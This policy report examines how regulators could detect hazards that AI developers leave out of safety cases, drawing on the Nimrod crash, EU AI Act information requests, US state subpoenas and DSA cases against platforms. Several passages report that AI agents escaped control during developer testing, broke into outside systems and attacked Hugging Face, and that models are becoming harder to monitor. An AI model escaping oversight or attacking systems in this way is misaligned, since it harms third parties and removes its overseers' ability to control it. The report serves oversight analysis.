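BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. At a meeting in August 2004, it presented the results to the ministry's Nimrod project team as finished. But it had left about 40% of the hazards "open", meaning that it hadn't shown they were under control, and about 30% "unclassified", meaning that it hadn't rated their risk. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had deliberately kept the scale of these gaps from its customer at the meeting.

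One of the unfinished entries, hazard H73, covered a fire involving the hot-air duct in the compartment where the fire on XV230 probably started. The safety case therefore listed the hazard but lacked a proper analysis of how fuel could reach the duct. Comparing the list with a standard checklist would not have revealed this gap.

The ministry had also hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave also criticised it for sending a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting and failing to ask useful questions there. The project team had given the work to a relatively junior person with too little supervision. The team accepted the safety case and later dealt with the outstanding hazards without adequate analysis.

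Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said the best chance of preventing the accident was lost because of it. He partly blamed its failure on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years. People who believed that saw little reason to look for hazards and treated the safety case as paperwork.

Nimrod is limited evidence against permissioning, because no outside regulator accepted the safety case. The Ministry of Defence owned the aircraft, needed it for operations and approved the documents itself. Haddon-Cave recommended an independent regulator, and the government created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. Nimrod still shows that hiring an adviser and requiring a signature provide no check if nobody reads the analysis. The unfinished hazard analysis was visible in BAE Systems' reports for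 two years before the crash.

### Paperwork and confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, criticized safety cases more broadly in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend toward confirmation bias, looking for evidence that supports their argument and discounting evidence against it. She thought analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, and she pointed out how little evidence there was that safety cases work better than other methods.

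Critics have raised similar objections to safety cases for AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues objected that a developer could present one compelling argument and then stop testing.

Feakins and colleagues accept that "paper safety" is a real danger but argue that the critics are describing safety cases done badly. In established practice, engineers are supposed to collect evidence about risk for the safety case from the start of design until the system is retired. They keep a hazard log, which records each hazard and what they have done about it, and add to it when a safeguard creates a new problem. For example, training a model on human ratings can make it refuse dangerous requests but also flatter its users.

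They find that much published work on AI safety cases falls short of this practice because it concentrates on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. They compare this with aviation, where trust in an aircraft rests partly on test flights that don't end in a crash and partly on the decisions engineers made while designing it. A developer that writes its safety case only after finishing a model can no longer change some of its design decisions.

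This answers the charge of paperwork well, but it is less convincing on confirmation bias, because a company can keep a hazard log for years and still be reluctant to add a hazard that would delay a launch. The paper also argues for its method but reports no experiment showing that developers who follow it miss fewer hazards. Its worked example claims that a frontier AI system will not lead to catastrophic impact, and supports this by examining two hazardous events: deceptive behaviour by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction. These are only illustrations, but a developer that made this argument in a real safety case would have to explain why no other event could cause a catastrophe.

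Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would start from what could go wrong. Some AI researchers have since proposed that a regulator review a risk case alongside the developer's safety case, which would at least give someone the job of arguing the other side. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Their historical point is fair, but it doesn't show that a document written by an opponent would fail to find missing hazards. Some outsiders have begun reviewing AI safety cases in roughly this adversarial way.

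### Does any AI law make release depend on acceptance?

None of the four laws compared earlier requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. Under the three state laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, a developer can publish its documents and release the model without waiting for a reply. The European Commission can, however, require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

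China comes closest to letting a regulator reject a safety case over a missing hazard. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies that offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, they must register before launching. But the hazards in the accompanying technical standard mostly concern the content a model produces, such as political material, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so this check would do little to reveal that a developer had ignored the possibility of escape.

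Licensing frontier models has also been discussed before in the United States. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly supported it, before policymakers' opinion shifted towards publishing safety frameworks instead.

The federal government has nevertheless begun to control some releases without a licensing law. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that the order expressly bars its use to create a mandatory licence. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration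 had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its description, because a developer that has seen a competitor lose market access can't treat the next request as entirely voluntary.

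This arrangement gives the government more power than the HSE has in one respect, since it can apparently stop a model without first publishing a standard, but it gives everyone else much less. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the administration still hadn't released its framework, so even the range of models it covers was unclear. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that the record behind a decision to designate a model is classified, and that developers have little ability to challenge the designation. An outside critic who suspects a missing hazard has no standard to cite and no way to learn whether officials considered the hazard.

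The Center for American Progress adds that officials could use such power to favour a political ally or punish a critic. It wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts. The British regime already has a published legal test, which makes it harder for officials to disguise a political refusal as a technical one.

### Three federal proposals

Three proposals in Congress would write federal control into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

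| Proposal | Would release need prior approval? | Who would test the model | Basis for stopping a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Independent verification organisations | The regulator withholds approval |
| SAFE AI Act | No general licence, but models must meet government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary finds the model unacceptably dangerous |
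| Revised FRONTIER Act | No | Independent verification organisations | The government finds the model dangerous; no binding federal safety standards |

Only the MONITOR Act would make release depend on acceptance in the British sense. Senator Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published its outline in November. Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", with civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would also let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, require human oversight and limit how fast a developer's models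 gain capabilities.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among its cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, under uniform standards meant to avoid differing state rules. Trahan's revised version would no longer override stronger state laws, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined it. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argues that this draft is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now.

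A regulator's ability to act on an omitted hazard depends crucially on what it has to prove. Officials with a power to block dangerous models need some reason to think a model is dangerous. If the developer never studied a hazard, that evidence may not exist, in which case the omission makes the release harder to block. Under the British test, the omission counts against the operator, because the operator has to demonstrate that it found the hazards.

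The SAFE AI Act could avoid this problem if government evaluators looked for the missing hazard themselves, or if the government wrote a standard that required a systematic search. The MONITOR Act could avoid it by making a credible search a condition of approval. Without that condition, a regulator could approve a model because it had passed every test that the developer or verifier thought of.

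Any such standard would also have to define which harms count. Feakins and colleagues note that one influential proposal for AI safety cases covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard only when the expected damage passes such a threshold, and who should decide. British regulators can use a statutory definition of a major accident and decades of experience with fires and explosions, but an AI regulator would have much less experience to draw on.

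### Can a regulator keep up?

A regulator can refuse a safety case for a missing hazard only if someone on its staff notices the gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise argues that a proposed release gate run through CAISI would bind only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Offshore inspectors can learn from many similar platforms that change slowly, but AI developers know more about their unreleased models than any official does, and they can usually pay experts more than a regulator can.

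The shortage of expertise is serious, but it is easier to fix because there are so few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Placing evaluators inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act would, could also give them details about tools and safeguards that outsiders lack. But evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for years may come to share the staff's assumptions, and QinetiQ's failure shows that formal independence doesn't guarantee a critical reading.

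The other main objection is delay. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and reportedly received permission for a broad launch 12 days later. If Britain's six-month notice period had started on the day of the preview, the model would still have been waiting in early December, after OpenAI had released its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A long wait could deprive people of useful models and keep a safer new model off the market while a more dangerous old one stayed in use. The administration seems to have been somewhat concerned about delay, because it settled on 30 days of access in its order after officials had considered a 90-day review.

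A shorter review leaves less time to find hazards the developer missed. One solution is to do most of the review before the model is finished. British operators already notify the regulator at the design stage, and an AI developer could submit its list of hazards and its method for finding them before training, then update both as test results came in. In the final review, the regulator would concentrate on what had changed.

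The proposals could also take effect too late to affect the next generations of models. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but that most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If the act became law on 1 January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028.

Even a prompt, expert review at release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible escaped during OpenAI's own testing. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing this problem, since its evaluators would test models before companies deployed them internally as well as before public release. But a model can act during training and testing, before any deployment, so to prevent another such attack, a regulator would have to examine the safety case for the tests themselves.

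## Can authorities compel AI developers to disclose risks they left out?

Authorities can order AI developers to hand over documents and answer questions about their risk assessments. The European Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, though lawyers disagree about whether it covers models still in testing. American state attorneys general can do much the same with subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testimony. A regulator reviewing a safety case has to wait for the developer to apply for permission, but the Commission and the attorneys general do not.

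How much a disclosure order reveals depends on why the hazard is missing from the risk assessment. If staff knew about the hazard and left it out, the company probably has emails or test logs about it. If nobody thought of it, the company has nothing to hand over. The regulator can then learn only that nobody looked, which may still be enough to show that the developer broke a duty to search for hazards.

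### The Commission's enforcement ladder

The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, with powers that range from informal talks to removing a model from the market. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains most of these powers (Christoph, 2026).

1. Compliance dialogue. AI Office staff discuss a developer's practices with the developer. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls these talks "a first tool of choice". Staff can suggest a missing hazard while it is still easy to add, but the developer doesn't have to agree.
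2. Information request (Article 91). The Commission can ask whether the developer considered a particular hazard and demand the records.
3. Model evaluation (Article 92). If the information isn't good enough, the Commission can test the model or appoint independent experts to do it. An alert from the EU's scientific panel can also lead to an evaluation. This step could reveal a hazard that the developer itself doesn't know about.
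4. Required measures (Article 93). The Commission can tell a developer to comply with its obligations, which might include redoing a careless assessment. It can also require safeguards, or have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding.
5. Fines (Article 101). The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To fill the gap, the Commission would probably need to require measures as well.

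The Commission can send an information request without first holding a dialogue with the developer, and it doesn't need an incident or a specific suspicion to do so. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it demand the documents a developer had to draw up under the act, or any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". Signatories of the Code of Practice have to compile a list of possible risks, so the Commission can ask for that list.

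Evaluations can go deeper. The law firm CMS noted that a draft regulation on them would let the Commission require access to source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the computers that host the model. The final regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. But evaluators still decide what to test for and can overlook the same hazard as the developer.

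### Why penalties for misleading replies matter

Every request under Article 91 must mention the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains fully responsible for the reply.

Suppose a developer's staff raised 12 hazards while assessing a model, and the final report covers nine. The developer may have had lawful reasons to drop the other three, and proving otherwise could take years. But if the Commission asks for every hazard that staff raised and the developer lists the same nine, the reply is incomplete whether or not the other three belonged in the report. The Commission would only have to show that the developer left known hazards out of its answer, not that a reasonable developer would have assessed them.

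A developer faces no penalty for truthfully answering that it never considered a hazard, but the answer could help prove that it failed to assess its risks properly. The developer therefore has a reason to carry out the missing assessment before it answers.

Christoph estimates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, while SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Not replying is safer at first because, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores a request risks a fine for not replying only after the Commission sends another.

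The penalty deters lying only if the Commission has some chance of detecting the lie. To do so, it would need evidence from an employee, an outside evaluator, another regulator or its own tests that contradicts the developer.

### What the Commission has asked so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

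A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). But far fewer may have been asked about safety. Euractiv reports that the AI Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright, and gives no figure for the safety questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received the safety questions. She said the request did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some.

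Virkkunen described questions on four subjects:

- how developers protect their models, physically and digitally, against theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give to external evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The question about outside recommendations is probably the most useful for finding omissions. If an evaluator urged a developer to test for a hazard and the developer declined, the developer would have to name the hazard and give its reason to answer truthfully. None of the questions Virkkunen described asked developers directly which hazards they had considered and rejected.

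In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, says the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

More of the Commission's questions to the two companies became public in November. According to a news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It is unclear from press accounts whether this was a second round of questions or a fuller description of October's.

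Asking how an incident changed a risk assessment is a good way to look for an omission. If the developer added a hazard, the Commission can ask why the earlier version lacked it. A developer that changed nothing has to explain why the old assessment was good enough. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which is a possible hazard rather than damage already done.

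Both companies replied, and the Commission was still assessing their answers in early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission has not announced a finding, required measure or fine, and the replies aren't public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the requests revealed any hazard the companies had left out.

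### Does the EU's power cover internal tests?

The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the act applies to the incidents. Bloomberg's sources said they could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The dispute also affects information requests, because Article 91 covers only information the Commission needs to assess compliance. A developer could argue that the Commission doesn't need records of tests the act doesn't regulate. The Commission could answer that an escape during testing is evidence about the risks of similar models on the market, which seems reasonable if the models are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's flagship model Sol was one of the models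 that escaped, which should help the Commission if OpenAI offered Sol in the EU. The Commission's argument is weaker for an experimental model that a developer never releases.

### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

Stan put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. If they did no other work, that would be roughly one person for each company that received a request in August. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

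With too few staff, the Commission is more likely to accept an incomplete reply. It takes a specialist to notice that a 50-page answer on cyberattacks never mentions the developer's own agents. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups said the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

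### How American states have used subpoenas

State attorneys general have mostly relied on laws that are not specific to AI. The broadest investigation began on 12 June 2026, when New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) lists the subjects as advertising, ways of keeping users engaged, consumer and health data, and the treatment of minors and older people. The states also asked about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" (Fortune, 2026).

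After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, 15 states wrote to the company. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told it to preserve its records, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show the tests were safe. They argued that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. A letter can't force a company to comply, but Alabama, one of the signatories, announced a subpoena on 24 August.

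The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Some of its instructions would be useful for finding omissions:

- OpenAI must supply earlier versions of each document, including drafts. If someone deleted a hazard before the final version, the draft would show it.
- OpenAI must state when it has no documents that answer a request. If it had no written policy for containing agents during tests, for example, it would have to admit it.
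- OpenAI must describe any document it withholds as legally privileged, so the state would at least know that the document exists.
- OpenAI must add to its answers if it later obtains new information.

California served its own subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). California's is the only state investigation into the attack with a publicly known result. In the complaint he filed on 16 November, the Attorney General says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also says that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it supplied little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

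If this is accurate, the investigation produced an important number but not the records needed to tell which of the 80 events involved a hazard that OpenAI's risk assessments had missed. A state generally has to go to court when a company resists a subpoena, whereas the Commission can impose a fine itself. California's lawsuit gives the state another chance to get those records, because each side in a civil case can demand evidence from the other.

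The number could also help the Commission, which asked OpenAI how many incidents had occurred. If OpenAI gave the Commission a much lower figure, the Commission could ask whether the reply was incomplete. OpenAI might have a good explanation, such as a narrower definition of an incident.

### Why these laws reach harms outside SB 53

Consumer protection law mainly concerns whether a business deceived people or treated them unfairly, so a state doesn't have to show that the harm meets SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A chatbot that flatters a vulnerable person into a dangerous decision is well outside SB 53, but the 42 states could still demand OpenAI's records on sycophancy. Consumer protection laws also apply in states without a frontier AI law. Alabama could investigate without California, New York or Illinois, none of which signed the 15-state letter.

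However, a state's case needs some connection to trade or consumers. A developer that never mentioned a hazard could argue that it deceived nobody, and that a test on its own computers isn't a consumer transaction. Alabama would have to answer these arguments to win a case, but it can ask for documents without winning one first. California's lawsuit also relies on public nuisance law, which covers dangers to the public and doesn't require a misleading statement.

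California has a further legal basis that applies only to OpenAI. A nonprofit controls the company, and the state's attorney general supervises charities. He agreed not to object to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring in return for the promises in his *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI promised, among other things, to keep taking measures to reduce risks "to teens and others" from developing and deploying AI. The agreement sets no minimum size of harm. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can also halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.

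Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, argues that the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 mostly covers models deployed outside the company. The agreement also covers development, so it gives the attorney general grounds to ask about internal tests that the framework may leave out. The agreement is not among the laws listed on the title page of California's complaint, and it may help uncover omissions mainly through the regular meetings it provides for.

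Senior OpenAI executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every three months, and more often if needed. The company must provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". The attorney general could use each meeting to ask what hazards staff had found since the last one. But the agreement doesn't list any safety questions that OpenAI must answer or set a fine for an incomplete reply. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

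### Asking without knowing what is missing

A regulator also can't ask about a particular hazard it hasn't thought of. Most of Alabama's requests, made after the hazard had already caused damage, show this problem. Eight concern the July attack, and three quote statements that OpenAI or journalists had already published.

The other five requests don't depend on knowing what went wrong, so a truthful reply could reveal a hazard that nobody in Alabama's government had thought of. Alabama asked OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of any model test, and to produce the related documents. It also asked for records of any other incidents in which models used credentials on public services or broke into computer systems, all policies on testing models safely, and any concerns about a lack of such policies.

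A regulator could put similar questions to every developer on a fixed schedule. Different questions would suit the different reasons a hazard goes missing.

| Why the hazard is missing | Standing question | What a truthful answer could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it | How did you search for hazards, and who took part? | A hurried search, or one without the right experts |
| Staff knew and left it out | Which concerns from staff or outside evaluators does the assessment omit, and why? | The hazard and the reason for leaving it out |
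| The developer set the scope too narrowly | Which uses, models and kinds of harm did you exclude? | Internal use, for example, that nobody assessed |
| It arose later | What unexpected behaviour have you seen since the last assessment, including cases that caused no harm? | An early warning of a new hazard |

The hardest case is a hazard that nobody thought of, but a regulator that questions several developers can compare their lists. Suppose each of five developers has a 60% chance of identifying a certain hazard, and they search independently. The chance that at least one of them lists it is

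1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99,

or 99%. The regulator could then ask the others why they had left it out. This is too optimistic, because developers read the same research and hire from the same small group of experts. If all five worked from one published list, comparing their answers would add almost nothing. Still, an individual company can't easily make the comparison, because it doesn't see its competitors' confidential assessments.

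Before the powers took effect, Christoph suggested that the AI Office ask all signatories of the Code how they were meeting their commitments. He argued that this would expose gaps before they became accepted practice. Article 91 seems to allow such requests, provided the Commission states its purpose and specifies what it wants. A request to list the hazards a developer considered and rejected would be specific enough to answer, unlike a request for everything it missed.

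American attorneys general are in a weaker position because they normally use subpoenas to investigate a possible violation. Sending every developer the same questions each year would be harder to justify. California's meetings with OpenAI avoid this problem for one company. A legislature could avoid it for the others by adding standing questions to the reports that frontier developers already send to the state.

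### Trade secrets and burden

Developers have good reasons to worry about what they hand over to authorities. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker or a competitor, and a government office that stores several companies' secrets is an attractive target for hackers. The EU's regulation on evaluations includes rules for protecting confidential information, but leaks could still happen.

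The objection is stronger for some requests than others. Model weights and source code are extremely valuable, and the Commission usually wouldn't need them to find out whether a developer had assessed a hazard. A list of rejected hazards, with a short reason for each, gives away much less. The regulator could start with the list and ask for technical details only where a reason looked weak. But if the list is kept confidential, outside experts can't check it for missing hazards.

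Complying can also take a lot of work. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI's agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files before and during the attack. Alabama asked for all documents relating to the attack and the tests behind it, which probably includes most of them. At a minute each, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 29 weeks to read all 70,000. OpenAI can afford that, and software could do much of the sorting, but a small developer facing several states at once might struggle. The state's lawyers would also have to find the few messages that mattered.

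A short standing questionnaire would be less work for both sides. But developers' lawyers might write one safe answer and resend it every year with the dates changed. To discourage this, the AI Office could check a few randomly chosen replies each year against the developers' internal records. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, so it probably couldn't check many more.

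## What happened when regulators challenged the risk assessments of online platforms?

Regulators have made online platforms redo risk assessments and, in one case, withdraw a product. The European Commission has fined two shopping sites a total of €750 million, wholly or partly for assessing their risks badly. These cases are the closest precedent for frontier AI because the laws work similarly. A platform assesses the risks of its own service and can launch without approval, but a regulator may later find that the assessment was inadequate.

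### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to "diligently" identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks of their services every year. The act groups the risks into four categories: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, public debate and public security; and health, children, gender-based violence and people's well-being. Companies must also consider how their design choices affect each risk, including the design of their recommender systems, the software that picks what each user sees.

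The DSA sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so it covers many harms that California's SB 53 leaves out. It also requires a company to do an assessment before deploying any function likely to have a "critical impact" on its risks. The company is the first to judge whether a new function's impact would be critical, so it can skip the assessment by deciding that the impact wouldn't be.

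An outside auditor checks each company's compliance every year, and the company publishes the audit and the risk assessment. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls these documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Critics can still search them to see whether a subject is missing.

Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks they have identified, so a company that leaves a risk out of its assessment may also avoid having to reduce it. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Users and campaign groups can complain, but only the Commission can enforce the duties on systemic risk, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains in *The Commission takes the lead*.

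These duties will soon apply directly to a frontier developer. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, with 159.1 million monthly users, according to its list of supervised services. The duties normally begin four months after designation, so OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT should be due around the end of 2026.

### TikTok Lite

In April 2024 TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers. On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to provide the risk assessment it should have carried out before the launch, but TikTok missed the deadline.

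The Commission opened formal proceedings on 22 April. It suspected that the rewards could be addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had launched them without properly assessing that risk. It also said it intended to suspend the reward programme across the EU while it investigated. TikTok itself suspended the programme two days later.

On 5 August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok. The company promised to withdraw the reward programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another one to get around the promise. The Commission imposed no fine and never formally decided whether TikTok had broken the law.

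The Commission could act this quickly partly because it didn't have to prove that the programme was addictive. It asked for a document that the law required TikTok to have before launch, and TikTok couldn't produce it on time. TikTok could also give up the programme easily, since it was new, ran in only two countries and was separate from the main app. But the case ended without a public answer on whether a proper assessment would have found the rewards dangerous.

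### Temu and AliExpress

Temu is an online marketplace that sells cheap goods, mostly from China. In May 2024 European consumer groups complained about it, and later that month the Commission designated it under the DSA. Temu completed its first risk assessment in October 2024. The Commission had sent two information requests by then, and it opened formal proceedings on 31 October.

The Commission fined Temu €200 million on 28 May 2026. In *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), it found three faults with the 2024 assessment:

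- Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site.
- It had seriously underestimated how often customers were likely to come across illegal products.
- It hadn't properly assessed how its recommender system, and its scheme for paying influencers to promote goods, could spread those products.

The third fault is the closest to an omission, because it concerns a way a known hazard could cause harm. The second is a dispute over an estimate. The first helps explain both, because Temu couldn't learn much about its own recommender system or sellers from general information about the industry. An AI developer could make the same mistake by copying hazards from a published list without studying what its own model can do.

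To test Temu's estimate, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site. A very high percentage of the chargers it bought failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could come off and choke a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities also supplied data.

The tests covered only selected categories, so they can't show what share of all Temu's products are illegal, but they were good evidence that the risk was serious. Suppose that 80% of a site's chargers fail and that chargers make up 1% of its sales. Faulty chargers would then be only 0.8% of its sales, but if each of Temu's 75 million monthly users in the EU bought one item a month, they would still buy 600,000 faulty chargers a month.

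Temu called the fine disproportionate. It said the decision concerned its first assessment and that it had since changed its systems, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*. The fine was about 0.4% of the 2024 revenue of Temu's parent company, PDD Holdings, well below the 6% maximum.

The DSA also required Temu to submit an action plan, which the Commission accepted on 26 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes the plan's main measures. Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform and measure whether its safeguards work. It will also examine the limits of its content moderation, whether its recommender system spreads illegal goods, and how sellers manipulate its features. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment, so the improved version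 should arrive about 28 months after the Commission opened the case.

Most of this plan consists of further risk assessment. The Commission is investigating Temu's safeguards separately, and on 17 November 2026 it provisionally found them inadequate. Temu had identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk categories but didn't prioritise them for physical checks, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026).

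The Commission opened proceedings against AliExpress, another marketplace, in March 2024 and fined it €550 million on 20 July 2026 for failing both to assess and to reduce the risk of illegal products. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, reports that AliExpress had overestimated how well its detection system worked and underestimated its moderators' workload. This is a useful precedent for AI, because a developer can list every hazard and still overestimate its safeguards.

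The Commission has been slower to reach final decisions about social media. It opened its first case against TikTok in February 2024. On 6 November 2026, it provisionally found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its main feed can draw people into long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

On 3 December the Commission made a similar provisional finding about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, in a case dating from April 2024. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it accepts that Meta had identified the general risk but objects that Meta hadn't sufficiently assessed specific tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos of public figures recommending an investment.

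One reason for the difference may be that a regulator can buy a charger and test it, but measuring how a video feed affects someone's mood is much harder. AI hazards also vary in how easy they are to test. A regulator can test whether a model will write malicious code, but would struggle to test whether years of talking to a chatbot make people worse at judging evidence.

### Grok on X

X, Elon Musk's social network, has been adding the AI chatbot Grok to its service since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and it produced the images. Suzanne Vergnolle, a legal scholar, writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

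Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. It is also examining whether X carried out a special assessment, and sent it to the Commission, before deploying functions that had a critical impact on those risks.

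Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports X produced under the DSA and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One report covered child sexual abuse material but rated its spread as a "low risk item". She also found that X took a narrow view of protecting children, concentrating on their age and their access to the site.

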